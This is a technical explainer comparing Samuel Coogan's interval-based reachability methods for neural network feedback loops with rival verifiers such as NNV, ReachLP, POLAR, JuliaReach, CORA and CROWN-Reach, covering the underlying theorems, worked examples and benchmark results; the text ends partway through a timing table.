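# How Samuel Coogan's interval methods compare with other verifiers of neural network feedback loops

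## Neural feedback loops and the tools that verify them

A neural feedback loop consists of a physical system (the plant) and a neural network that reads the plant's state and sets its control input. Verifying the loop means proving that it will reach its goal and avoid unsafe states from every starting state, and under every disturbance, that its designer allows for. Samuel Coogan, a control theorist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has developed a family of verification methods with Saber Jafarpour and Akash Harapanahalli. Their methods draw a box around all the states the system could be in at a given time and compute how the box's corners move. Most other tools use more complex shapes, which can fit the true set of states more closely but generally take more computation.

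### A car, an obstacle and a box of starts

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, take a car as a test case. Four numbers describe its state: two coordinates of position, a heading and a speed. The controller sets two inputs, the driving force and the angle of the front wheels. The car starts near the point (8, 8) and has to drive to the origin, and a circular obstacle of radius 2.4 sits at (4, 4), on the straight line between the two. (The same authors' longer journal paper, *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), reuses the controller and gives the radius as 2.)

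The controller is a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained to imitate a program that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next five seconds of driving. Simulating 65,000 drives with this program produced 1.3 million pairs of state and control for training. With the network, the car doesn't need to solve the optimisation problem repeatedly, but the network only approximates the program, and its training doesn't guarantee that the car will miss the obstacle. Slight changes in a neural network's input can also cause large changes in its output, and these can build up in a feedback loop.

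The car may start with each position coordinate anywhere from 7.9 to 8.1, its speed from 1.99 to 2.01, and its heading within 0.01 radians of −120 degrees. These ranges form a small four-dimensional box, which could represent the error in the car's position estimate. Simulation alone cannot prove the car safe, because the box contains infinitely many starting states and an engineer can simulate only finitely many.

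The plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control input and w a disturbance, such as an error in the force. The network supplies u = N(x). The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the loop can be in at time t, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. The car is safe if its reachable set never touches the obstacle during the drive, and it succeeds if the reachable set at the end lies inside the target region.

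Nobody can compute the exact reachable set of such a system in general, so the tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some extra states. If the over-approximation doesn't touch the obstacle, the car won't hit it. But the proof can fail even when the car is safe. Suppose the car's true positions all clear the obstacle by 0.1, and the computed set extends 0.2 beyond them on that side. The computed set then overlaps the obstacle, so the proof fails. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) want tight sets in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* because a looser set makes verification more likely to fail on a system that meets its specification.

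### Where the looseness comes from

One source of looseness is the shape of the set. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and its possible starting states form an upright square with sides of length 1. After one step the true set is a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of about 1.41. The corners of that box contain states that the system cannot reach, but the next step rotates the whole box and encloses it in a larger one. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, while the computed box has sides of length 16. This growth of error through repeated enclosure is called the *wrapping effect*.

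Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes reduces the overestimate. Cutting the square in this example into a ten-by-ten grid and following each cell separately gives boxes that together span 2.5 after eight steps, instead of 16. This takes a hundred computations instead of one, and the same grid in four dimensions would take ten thousand. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend splitting for sets that are large but low-dimensional.

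Looseness also arises in the arithmetic, before any set moves. An *inclusion function* takes a box of inputs to a function and returns a box that contains every output. A function has many inclusion functions, some tighter than others. In the journal paper, Jafarpour and colleagues compare several on an example that includes the expression x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1. The simplest method bounds each part and adds the results: the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and the product term between −0.02 and 0.02, so the total lies between −0.22 and 0.22. But the sum reaches −0.2 only when both variables equal −0.1, and there the product term is +0.02. The true minimum is −0.18. The simple method's bound is correct but loose, because the method lets the same variables take different values in different parts of the expression.

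Another of their inclusion functions, which linearises the expression around a corner of the box, returns the exact range here, from −0.18 to 0.22. But no single inclusion function is always best. On (x₁ + x₂)², the simple method returns the exact range, from 0 to 0.04, while the corner method returns a much wider one that reaches down to −0.12.

### What CROWN returns

The car's network has too many neurons to write out and bound by hand. Coogan's group and several rivals rely on a method called CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer.

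Each neuron in a network forms a weighted sum y of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common one is the ReLU, which returns y when y is positive and zero otherwise. CROWN replaces the curve with two straight lines, one above it and one below, over the range that y can take. If y lies between −1 and 2, for instance, the line ⅔(y + 1) stays above the ReLU and the line y stays below it. The method then works back from the network's output to its input, layer by layer. At each neuron it picks the upper or the lower line according to the sign of the weight that follows. Since a combination of straight-line functions is again a straight-line function, the result is a pair of affine bounds on the whole network:

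Cx + d ≤ N(x) ≤ C′x + d′, for every x in the given box.

For the car, C and C′ are tables of numbers with two rows, one per control input, and four columns, one per state variable; d and d′ are constant offsets. The bounds hold only on the box for which CROWN computed them, so a verifier has to run CROWN again as the box moves. The bounds tighten as the box shrinks, because a curve departs less from a straight line over a short range. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

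A verifier can turn these bounds into an inclusion function by evaluating them at corners of the box. To get the highest possible output, it uses the upper end of a state variable's range where the entry of C′ is positive and the lower end where it is negative. This gives a minimum and a maximum for each control input but loses the information about which control goes with which state.

### Why bounding the controller separately is too pessimistic

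The simplest way to verify a loop is to compute the range of the controller's output and then assume the plant can receive any control in that range at any state. Jafarpour and colleagues show in the journal paper how poorly this can work, using a plant that is stable without control and a linear controller that makes it more stable. The second of the plant's two state variables changes at the rate x₁ − 2x₂ + u, and the controller sets u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

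In the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the controller's output at the point (0, 1) on the upper edge is −3, so x₂ changes at the rate −5 and the state moves back into the square. At the opposite point, (0, −1), the output is +3. A method that uses only the controller's output range must therefore allow for +3 at the upper edge too, where x₂ would change at the rate +1 and the state would leave the square. Such a method fails for the same reason on every box centred on the origin, whatever its proportions. A method that substitutes the formula for u into the plant can combine the control terms with the plant's own terms and prove that the state never leaves the square. This proof works for any box whose width is between half and two and a half times its height.

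Everett and colleagues make the same objection to separate bounding, arguing that, except in pathological cases, a controller does not apply both of its extreme outputs at every state.

In the journal paper, Jafarpour and colleagues divide existing tools along this line. An *input-output approach* bounds the controller's output range first, then treats the control as an arbitrary disturbance. It works with almost any network and plant and usually takes little computation, but it cannot account for the controller's stabilising effect on the system. A *functional approach* keeps the control as a function of the state, at least approximately, so that its effects can cancel other terms. They give NNV as an example of the input-output approach and class ReachLP, Verisig 2.0, POLAR and JuliaReach as functional. They consider functional methods often computationally demanding and generally poor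 at scaling to large systems. However, they are proposing an alternative, and their list omits CORA and CROWN-Reach, two of the tools that entered the most recent competition.

### The rival tools

**NNV** represents sets as *star sets*. A star set consists of a centre point plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A ReLU network cuts a star set into pieces according to which neurons are active, and each piece is again a star set. NNV can keep all the pieces, which gives an exact answer, or cover them with a larger set, which is quicker. *NNV* (2020) offers both options for linear plants whose controllers use piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU. For nonlinear plants it pairs star sets for the network with *zonotopes* for the plant, using the CORA tool. (A zonotope is a star set whose weights each range freely between −1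 and 1.)

The input-output label therefore fits NNV only partly, because an exact analysis cannot treat the control as a free disturbance. NNV also handles nonlinear plants, although *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) lists it under linear ones. The current version, NNV3, still relies on star sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), and its developers have added an option for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

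Coogan's group calls the method of Everett and colleagues **ReachLP**. It applies to linear plants that move in discrete time steps, and it substitutes CROWN's affine bounds into the plant's equation. If there is one state variable x and the next state is ax + bN(x), with b positive, then the next state is at most (a + bC′)x + bd′. When a and b are both 1 and C′ is −0.6, the coefficient of x falls from 1 to 0.4. Bounding ax and bN(x) separately misses this cancellation. In higher dimensions, the method describes the next set by its faces and solves a linear program for each face, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The sets can be boxes or general polytopes (shapes with flat faces), and for boxes a formula replaces the linear program. Everett and colleagues also cover sensor noise and limits on the control, and extend the method to plants with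 polynomial terms.

**Verisig** (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) converts a sigmoid neural network into a *hybrid system*, one that alternates between continuous motion and sudden switches of mode. This is possible because the sigmoid function σ satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a differential equation can reproduce what each neuron computes. *Verisig* then joins the hybrid system to the plant and passes the combination to an existing tool for hybrid systems. The construction depends on sigmoid-type activations, so it does not carry over to ReLU networks. Verisig 2.0 followed in 2021 and uses "Taylor model preconditioning", according to its title as cited in *POLAR-Express* (2023).

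A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x equals x to within 0.021. Because the polynomial keeps track of how sin x depends on x, subtracting x from this Taylor model leaves an error of at most 0.021. Subtracting using only the ranges of sin x and x would give a difference of up to 0.98. Preconditioning is a change of coordinates that slows the growth of the error interval.

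**POLAR** passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. The ReLU has a kink at zero and hence no Taylor polynomial there, so *POLAR* (2021) uses Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at evenly spaced points and need no derivatives. Re-enclosing the error intervals at every layer would bring back the wrapping effect, so POLAR carries them as symbols through the linear parts of the network. Its developers stress, in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (2022), that the tool approximates the map from starting states to later states, not merely the range of those later states. This makes it a clear case of the functional approach.

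**JuliaReach** uses Taylor models with interval coefficients to follow the plant and zonotopes to carry the set of states through the network. It has to convert between the two whenever the controller updates its output. Its developers describe it in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), the latest report of a yearly friendly competition among verification tools for neural feedback loops.

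**CORA** uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which extend zonotopes by allowing products of the weights. These sets can be curved and non-convex, and many operations on them take polynomial time. CORA encloses the network's output layer by layer and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons. Its developers usually begin with random simulations. If a simulation violates the specification, CORA confirms the violation with a rigorous reachability computation; otherwise it tries to prove the system safe.

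**CROWN-Reach** comes from a group that includes Huan Zhang, the first author of the CROWN paper. It bounds the network with CROWN or a refined variant, tracks the plant's state with Taylor models, and combines the two symbolically, so the control stays a function of the state. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the set of input states and processes the pieces in parallel. It also counts as a functional method under the journal paper's definition.

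Like ReachLP and CROWN-Reach, Coogan's method uses CROWN, but it represents reachable sets only as boxes. A single trajectory of an "embedding system", which has twice as many state variables as the plant, gives two opposite corners of the box over time. The group's current software, immrax, also includes an algorithm that uses polytopes.

| Tool | Set shape | Plants | Treatment of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
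| NNV | Star sets; zonotopes for nonlinear plants | Linear and nonlinear | Star sets, exact or over-approximate |
| ReachLP | Boxes or polytopes | Linear, discrete-time; extension to polynomial terms | CROWN |
| Verisig | Taylor models (version 2.0) | Nonlinear and hybrid | Equivalent hybrid system; Taylor models in version 2.0 |
| POLAR | Taylor models | Nonlinear | Taylor models and Bernstein polynomials |
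| JuliaReach | Taylor models and zonotopes | Nonlinear | Zonotopes |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Linear and nonlinear | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models, with input splitting | Nonlinear | CROWN and α-CROWN |
| Coogan's interval method | Boxes | Linear and nonlinear | CROWN, or another verifier that supplies suitable bounds |

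## What the theorems say about tightness and cost

Coogan's method tracks two opposite corners of its box. The lower corner p holds the smallest value of each state variable, and the upper corner q holds the largest. For a system with 200 state variables, it tracks 400 numbers.

### The embedding system

Suppose the box contains every reachable state at some moment. A state can leave through the upper face of variable i only after reaching that face, where xᵢ = qᵢ. The face therefore has to move only as fast as the largest ẋᵢ on it, not the largest in the whole box. Take the plant ẋ = −x with x between −1 and 1. At the upper end, x is 1 and ẋ is −1, so the end moves inward, as the true set does. A method that used the largest ẋ in the whole range, which is +1 at x = −1, would push the upper end outward.

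The *embedding system* applies this rule to all 2n faces:

ṗᵢ = a lower bound on fᵢ over the face where xᵢ = pᵢ

q̇ᵢ = an upper bound on fᵢ over the face where xᵢ = qᵢ

The other state variables and the disturbance range over all their allowed values. These are ordinary differential equations for p and q. A single trajectory, started from the corners of the starting box, gives a box for every later time.

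Jafarpour and colleagues prove that this box always contains the reachable set. They start with the tightest embedding system, which uses the exact minimum and maximum of fᵢ on each face. In this system, a box that contains another at the start contains it at all later times. A single starting state is a box of zero size, and under a given disturbance its embedding trajectory is the state's own trajectory, so that trajectory stays inside the larger box. Looser bounds on fᵢ can only enlarge this box, so the result holds for them too.

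The bounds on the plant can be computed in several ways. In their conference paper, Jafarpour and colleagues use a *decomposition function*, which takes two states instead of one. It equals f when the two states are the same, rises with the first and falls with the second. For x₁ − x₂, it takes x₁ from the first state and x₂ from the second. Entering p first and q second gives a lower bound, and swapping them gives an upper bound. For the car, they had to assemble this function from separate pieces for the sine, the cosine and the product. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents software that automates this step by replacing each elementary operation in f with its interval version. The journal paper's theorem holds for any inclusion function of the plant.

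### Global, hybrid and local bounds on the controller

To bound fᵢ on a face, the method also needs a range for the control input, which it gets from CROWN's affine bounds. The conference paper gives three ways to get this range, which differ in the region over which CROWN computes its bounds and the region over which the method evaluates them.

| Variant | CROWN computes bounds over | The method evaluates them over | CROWN calls per step |
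|---|---|---|---|
| Global | The whole box | The whole box | 1 |
| Hybrid | The whole box | Each face | 1 |
| Local | Each face separately | That face | n |

Bounding u on each face separately makes a large difference in the journal paper's two-variable plant, where x₂ changes at the rate x₁ − 2x₂ + u and u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. Over the whole square from −1 to 1, u ranges from −6 to 6, so on the upper face, where x₂ = 1, the global variant allows a rate as high as 1 − 2 + 6 = 5. But on that face u ranges only from −6 to 0, so the hybrid variant gets at most 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 and the face moves inward. The local variant gives the same answer because CROWN's bounds are exact for a linear controller. With a real network, the bounds are usually tighter over a face than over the whole box, which is why the local variant recomputes them.

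For ReLU networks, Jafarpour and colleagues state a theorem that the local box always lies inside the hybrid box, and the hybrid box inside the global one. The second inclusion is easy to see at any given moment, because the hybrid and global methods use the same affine bounds, but the hybrid method applies them only to a face of the box. The rest of the proof assumes that CROWN's bounds tighten whenever the box shrinks, which isn't always true.

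The trouble comes from the line that CROWN places below each ReLU. Zhang and colleagues propose using the line y when the neuron's input range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and the constant zero otherwise. Consider the controller u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a plant with ẋ₁ = −u and ẋ₂ = 0. Let x₁ lie between −1.5 and 0, and x₂ between −0.5 and 1:

- Over the whole box, x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 1, so CROWN uses zero as the lower line. The hybrid variant finds that u is never negative, and the upper face of x₁ stays where it is.
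- On the upper face, where x₁ = 0, the sum ranges from −0.5 to 1, so CROWN switches to the line y. The local variant now allows u to be −0.5, and the face moves outward at a rate of 0.5.

The hybrid box is tighter here, contrary to the ordering in the theorem. Using zero as the lower line in both cases would remove the difference in this example. The ordering is therefore reasonable to expect, but it isn't guaranteed for every version of CROWN. The enclosure theorem doesn't depend on the ordering, and all three boxes still contain the reachable set.

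The number of operations in a CROWN call grows as k²N³ for a network with k layers of N neurons each. Zhang and colleagues derive this from the way CROWN works backwards through the network. Bounding one layer in terms of the input takes up to k multiplications of N-by-N weight matrices, each requiring about N³ operations. CROWN repeats this for every layer in turn, because it has to compute a neuron's input range before choosing that neuron's lines. Doubling the width of a network therefore multiplies the number of operations by about eight, and doubling its depth multiplies it by about four.

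The global and hybrid variants call CROWN once per integration step, regardless of the number of state variables. For a plant with n state variables, the local variant calls it n times per step by the paper's count, or four times for the car. (A box has 2n faces, so a separate call for each would double this figure.) The hybrid variant thus keeps the main benefit of looking at faces while making only as many CROWN calls as the global one. These counts cover only Coogan's method, so benchmarks are needed to determine whether rival tools are slower.

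### Cancellation in linear plants

Looking at faces fixes the value of one state variable. It doesn't help when the plant and the controller respond in opposite ways to a different variable. Suppose that

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u, with u = −0.9x₂ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Bounding the two terms separately gives −1 to 1 for x₂ and −0.9 to 0.9 for u, so ẋ₁ appears to lie between −1.9 and 1.9. Adding them first gives ẋ₁ = 0.1x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The box widens in the x₁ direction at a rate of 3.8 with the first pair of bounds and 0.2 with the second. Considering only a face of the box where x₁ is fixed changes neither pair, because x₂ still takes all its values there.

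The journal paper's two forms differ in when they bound the control. The *interconnection-based* form, which is the hybrid variant with a free choice of inclusion function for the plant, bounds the control on each face and then passes the resulting range to the plant. The *interaction-based* form keeps the control as an affine function of the state and combines it with the plant's terms before bounding anything.

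For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu + Dw, both have short formulas. Write M⁺ for a matrix M with its negative entries set to zero, and M⁻ for M with its positive entries set to zero. The smallest value of Mx over a box is then M⁺p + M⁻q, since positive coefficients call for the lowest values of x and negative ones for the highest. CROWN's lower and upper coefficients, C and C′, enter the lower bound on ẋ through the matrix R = B⁺C + B⁻C′. Leaving aside the constant and disturbance terms, which are the same in both, the lower bounds are:

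- interconnection-based: (A⁺ + R⁺)p + (A⁻ + R⁻)q
- interaction-based: (A + R)⁺p + (A + R)⁻q

The upper bounds follow the same pattern. The interconnection-based form splits A and R by sign separately, so a coefficient of 1 in A and one of −0.9 in R both add to the width of the result. The interaction-based form adds A and R before splitting by sign, so only the net coefficient of 0.1 adds to the width. In the embedding system, each face also fixes its own variable, so both forms combine the terms in that variable without loss.

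In the two-variable plant above, the plant contributes a coefficient of 1 on x₁ and the controller contributes −3. On the upper face of the square, the interconnection-based form gives a lower bound of 1 on the rate at which x₂ falls, and the interaction-based form gives a lower bound of 3. The interconnection-based form can prove that the state never leaves a centred box whose width is between 0.5 and 1.25 times its height. The interaction-based form raises the upper limit to 2.5, which gives the same range as substituting the controller's formula directly.

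Jafarpour and colleagues prove a general theorem that, for a linear plant, the interaction-based box lies inside the interconnection-based box at all times. For any one box and one set of CROWN bounds, this follows because the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. Extending the comparison through time requires more, because the two boxes diverge and CROWN then computes different bounds for each. The theorem holds when these affine bounds tighten as boxes shrink. Jafarpour and colleagues call this monotonicity easy to check, but it can fail here too because CROWN's lower line switches.

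### Nonlinear plants

A nonlinear plant has no fixed matrix A to add to R, so the interaction-based form uses bounds on the plant's partial derivatives instead. It starts from a corner of the box, where the value of f is known, and bounds how much f can change between that corner and any other state in the box. It then substitutes CROWN's affine bounds for the control and collects the coefficients of each state variable before splitting them by sign.

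Replace the plant in the earlier example with ẋ₁ = sin x₂ + u, and keep the controller u = −0.9x₂. For x₂ between −1 and 1, the slope of the sine lies between 0.54 and 1. At the lower end, x₂ = −1, the sine is −0.84. Everywhere else in the range it is therefore at least −0.84 + 0.54(x₂ + 1) and at most −0.84 + (x₂ + 1). Adding the control to both gives

−0.30 − 0.36x₂ ≤ ẋ₁ ≤ 0.16 + 0.1x₂,

which puts ẋ₁ between −0.66 and 0.26. Starting from the other end, x₂ = 1, gives −0.26 to 0.66. Both ranges are valid, so ẋ₁ must lie in their overlap, from −0.26 to 0.26. Separate bounds give −1.74 to 1.74, while the true range is about −0.06 to 0.06. The method has recovered most of the cancellation but not all of it, because it only combines first-order terms.

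Corners are useful here because x₂ + 1 is never negative inside the box, so the larger slope always gives the upper bound. This isn't true for the midpoint, because the difference between another state and the midpoint can be positive or negative. Jafarpour and colleagues report that combining a few corners sometimes makes the result much tighter with little extra computation.

The theorems don't establish which form is tighter for nonlinear plants, and a small example shows that neither always is. Let ẋ₁ = x₂² + u with u = −0.1x₂, again with x₂ between −1 and 1. Ordinary interval arithmetic puts the square between 0 and 1, so the interconnection-based form returns −0.1 to 1.1, which is nearly exact. The slope of x₂² ranges from −2 to 2, and the interaction-based form, starting from x₂ = −1, returns −3.1 to 4.9. Its result is wider because there is little cancellation to gain here and the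 bounds on the derivative are poor. These bounds also get worse as a box grows, so the interaction-based form can be tighter early in a run and looser later.

A user can compute both forms and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. The result is at least as tight as either form at each evaluation. The interaction-based form generally takes more computation because it needs derivative bounds. It also requires a continuously differentiable plant and a network verifier that returns affine bounds. The interconnection-based form works with any verifier that returns a range for the network's output.

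### The link to ReachLP

Jafarpour and colleagues note that, for linear plants, the interaction-based bound coincides with the earlier Lemma IV.3 of the ReachLP paper, a formula that replaces the linear program when the sets are boxes. There, Everett and colleagues combine the plant and the controller into a single affine function. To find its maximum over a box, they take its value at the centre and add, for each variable, half the box's width along that variable times the absolute value of the variable's coefficient. In the example with ẋ₁ = 0.1x₂, this gives 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Choosing a corner by the sign of each coefficient gives the same number.

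Because ReachLP works in discrete time, the conference paper states the match for *Euler's method*, which approximates a differential equation by assuming that the rate of change stays constant over a short step h. Applying Euler's method to the embedding system gives the same boxes as applying it to the plant and then using ReachLP's formula, provided that h is small enough. The limit on h comes from each variable's effect on its own rate of change. If xᵢ changes at the rate −5xᵢ plus other terms, its next value is (1 − 5h)xᵢ plus other terms. When h is below 0.2, the coefficient of xᵢ is positive, so the upper end of its range leads to the new upper end, as in the embedding system. When h is above 0.2, the coefficient is negative, so the upper end leads to the new lower end.

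The advance over ReachLP is therefore the extension to nonlinear plants in continuous time and a freer choice of network verifier. Everett and colleagues, however, already allow polynomial terms in the plant, and they say that another relaxation method can replace CROWN if it returns the same kind of affine bounds. The interaction-based form also needs affine bounds of this kind, so only the interconnection-based form accepts verifiers that ReachLP could not use.

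### What a box cannot follow

The computed box can be loose even when the bounds on every face are exact. One example is a plant that rotates its state steadily, with ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁, starting from a square of states centred on the origin. The highest outward speed on the right-hand face equals half the square's width. The same is true of the other faces, so the computed square grows exponentially. After one full turn the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is about 535 times as wide as it was at the start. Re-enclosing the set eight times per turn, as in the earlier example of the wrapping effect, made it only 16 times as wide. The embedding system's square grows more because the system in effect re-encloses the set continuously.

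The factor of 535 is the same for a starting square of any size, so halving the square only halves the error. Jafarpour and colleagues acknowledge that even with the best possible inclusion function, the error can be proportional to the size of the starting set. The polytope algorithm in immrax allows tilted faces, which can follow such motions more closely.

### From the theorem to the computer

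The theorems assume that the control input changes continuously with the state, but many digital controllers update it at fixed times and hold it constant in between. The interconnection-based form extends easily to this case because it can hold the computed control range constant too. The interaction-based form is harder to adapt because it cancels the control against the current state, while the held control depends on an earlier one. It therefore needs a bound on the difference between the two states. Jafarpour and colleagues omit this calculation from the paper and refer readers to their code.

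A more basic gap is that the enclosure theorem applies to the exact trajectory of the embedding system, which a computer only approximates. All the continuous-time experiments in the journal paper use Euler's method, with steps from 0.005 to 0.125. In the conference paper, Jafarpour and colleagues use both Euler's method and a more accurate Runge–Kutta method for a quadrotor. Neither paper bounds the error from this approximation. Tools based on Taylor models include such a bound in their error intervals.

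The omission can make a computed box too small. Take the plant ẋ = x with starting states between 0.9 and 1.1. The embedding system is exact here, and after one unit of time the reachable set extends from 2.45 to 2.99. Euler's method with a step of 0.125, the step used for the car in the journal paper, gives 2.31 to 2.82. The box misses every state between 2.82 and 2.99, so a check against it would not detect a possible collision with an obstacle at 2.9. For many systems, the box will be loose enough to contain the reachable set despite the integration error, but the papers don't prove this for their examples. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the result is still not a proof.

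Plants defined in discrete time have no such error, because each step is exact apart from rounding. Rounding is a smaller gap of the same kind, and Harapanahalli and colleagues say a future version of their toolbox will account for floating-point error. The published continuous-time runs are therefore numerical approximations of a proven enclosure. Their running times also exclude the work of bounding the integration error, which takes up part of the running time of Taylor-model tools.

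## The authors' own benchmark comparisons

Coogan's group published its main comparisons with other tools in 2023 and 2024. The group ran them with ReachMM, a Python program that bounds the plant with the group's interval toolbox and the network with auto_LiRPA, a library that implements CROWN. Jafarpour and colleagues report that they ran every experiment in the journal paper on one desktop computer and averaged most times over 100 runs. Using one computer removes differences in hardware, but the authors still chose the problems and the rival tools' settings.

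### A linear quadrotor

In the conference paper, Jafarpour and colleagues test a linear model of a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors. The model's six state variables are the quadrotor's position and velocity in three dimensions. The controller, which they take from the ReachLP paper, has two layers of 32 neurons. The starting box is 0.1 wide in each position coordinate and 0.02 wide in each velocity.

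They integrate the embedding system with a Runge–Kutta method and with Euler's method at steps of 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. Euler's method with the 0.1-second step, which equals the interval between controller updates, gives sets very similar to ReachLP's. ReachLP took 0.113 seconds on the same computer. The theorems imply this agreement for small enough steps, so the experiment confirms that the two programs compute nearly the same bound and gives no reason to prefer either on tightness.

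### The car, with the group's own variants

The same paper compares the global, hybrid and local variants on the car from the first section. ReachMM cut the set into 16 boxes, with one cut per state variable, and repeated this at every control update. The hybrid and local boxes were close in size and much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid variant took about as long as the global one and much less time than the local one.

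The journal paper returns to the car, which it calls a bicycle model, and follows it for 1.5 seconds from a smaller box near (8, 7). Treating the control as an arbitrary disturbance was fastest and least accurate. The interconnection-based form took slightly longer and gave tighter boxes. The interaction-based form was notably slower. It was tighter at first but loosened over longer horizons, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to its derivative bounds.

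A refinement they call the mixed form helped considerably and barely changed the running time. It moves from the corner of the box to another state one variable at a time, so each derivative needs a bound only over the variables that have already moved. For the product x₁x₂, with both variables between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 1, the ordinary corner method gives an upper bound of 5, and the mixed form gives 3.

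Neither car experiment included a competing tool. The experiments show how much more time the group's variants need to produce tighter bounds, but not how any variant compares with POLAR or JuliaReach on the same car.

### Splitting boxes only where they grow

A single run of ReachMM takes little computation, so it can split the starting set. The simplest scheme, *uniform partitioning*, uses the equal grid from the earlier rotation example and puts as much computation into cells that shrink as into cells that grow.

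In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) propose splitting only the boxes that are about to grow too wide. The algorithm follows each box for a fraction of the control interval and extrapolates its growth to the end. For example, a box that is 0.09 wide and grows by 2% in the first tenth of the interval would, at that rate, grow by 22% by the end, to about 0.11. If the user has set a limit of 0.1, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and halves the box along every axis, which gives four boxes in two dimensions and sixteen in four.

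The user also sets two maximum depths, one for cutting boxes and one for calling CROWN. Boxes below the second depth reuse the network bounds of the larger box that contains them. This saves time because CROWN is usually the slowest step.

Harapanahalli and colleagues support the design with an error bound. With continuously updated control, the distance between the box's corners and any true trajectory inside it is at most

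e^(ct) × (initial distance) + (network term) + (disturbance term).

The error due to the starting box's width decays if c, the contraction rate of the embedding system, is negative, and can grow exponentially if c is positive. Cutting boxes reduces the first term without new CROWN calls. Reducing the network term requires tighter network bounds, which CROWN can supply if it runs on smaller boxes.

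On the car, the adaptive scheme improved modestly on uniform cutting. With CROWN running on boxes cut once, it reduced the time from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds and the volume of the final enclosing box from 1.99 to 1.69. Running CROWN one level deeper reduced the volume further, to 0.79, but roughly doubled the time, to 3.33 seconds. Most of the extra tightness in this experiment therefore came from better network bounds.

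### The double integrator

The double integrator is a standard test plant with two state variables, position and velocity, and a control input that sets the acceleration. This version runs in discrete steps, so it has no integration error. The controller, again from the ReachLP paper, has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Each tool computes the reachable set after five steps, starting from a square with sides of length 0.5.

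ReachMM's opponents were two versions of ReachLP and a tool called ReachLipBnB. One version of ReachLP cuts the starting set uniformly, and the other uses simulated trajectories to decide where to cut. ReachLipBnB, by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, bounds how sharply the network's output can change with its input and keeps splitting the set to refine the result. The authors ran each tool with a coarse and a fine setting:

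| Tool and partitioning | Coarse: time (s) | Coarse: area | Fine: time (s) | Fine: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM, contraction-guided (journal paper) | 0.103 | 0.062 | 1.762 | 0.0099 |
| ReachMM, contraction-guided (partitioning paper) | 0.079 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM, uniform (partitioning paper) | 0.259 | 0.15 | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP, uniform | 0.212 | 0.15 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
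| ReachLP, simulation-guided | 0.913 | 0.53 | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 | 0.54 | 3.681 | 0.012 |

In the journal paper, ReachMM's fine setting took 1.762 seconds and uniform ReachLP took 3.149 seconds, and their areas were almost equal. Both use the same underlying bound for this plant, so the difference in time must come from the partitioning or the implementation.

The uniform runs help separate the two. At the coarse setting, ReachMM cut the square into 16 cells. ReachLP's setting was "4", which probably means four cells along each axis, or 16 in all, because both tools computed an area of 0.15. ReachLP was slightly faster at this setting.

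At the fine setting, ReachMM followed 4,096 cells but needed CROWN bounds for only 16 larger boxes. If ReachLP's setting of "16" also counts cells per axis, it followed 256 cells and needed separate network bounds for each. ReachMM took less than half as long as ReachLP, and the area it computed was 10% smaller. The most likely reason is that ReachMM shares network bounds between cells, although the two programs may differ in other ways.

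It is less clear how much the contraction-guided scheme adds. In the partitioning paper, it cut the fine setting's time from 1.466 seconds with uniform partitioning to 0.833 seconds and also reduced the area. But in the journal paper, the same setting took longer (1.762 seconds) and gave a larger area than the earlier uniform run. The rivals' times and standard deviations are identical in both papers, so the journal paper almost certainly reuses the earlier measurements for the rivals alongside new ones for ReachMM.

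ReachMM is faster than uniform ReachLP at the fine setting in both papers, by a factor of about 1.8 or 3.8. This is the only experiment in which the authors report both running time and set size for every tool. It covers one small plant and one network with 15 hidden neurons.

### Three competition problems

Jafarpour and colleagues timed ReachMM against POLAR and JuliaReach on three problems with nonlinear plants from the 2022 ARCH competition. In all three, the controller updates at fixed times and holds its output constant between updates.

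| Problem | State variables | ReachMM (s) | POLAR (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.398 | 1.388 | 0.255 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 0.243 | 43.696 | not run |
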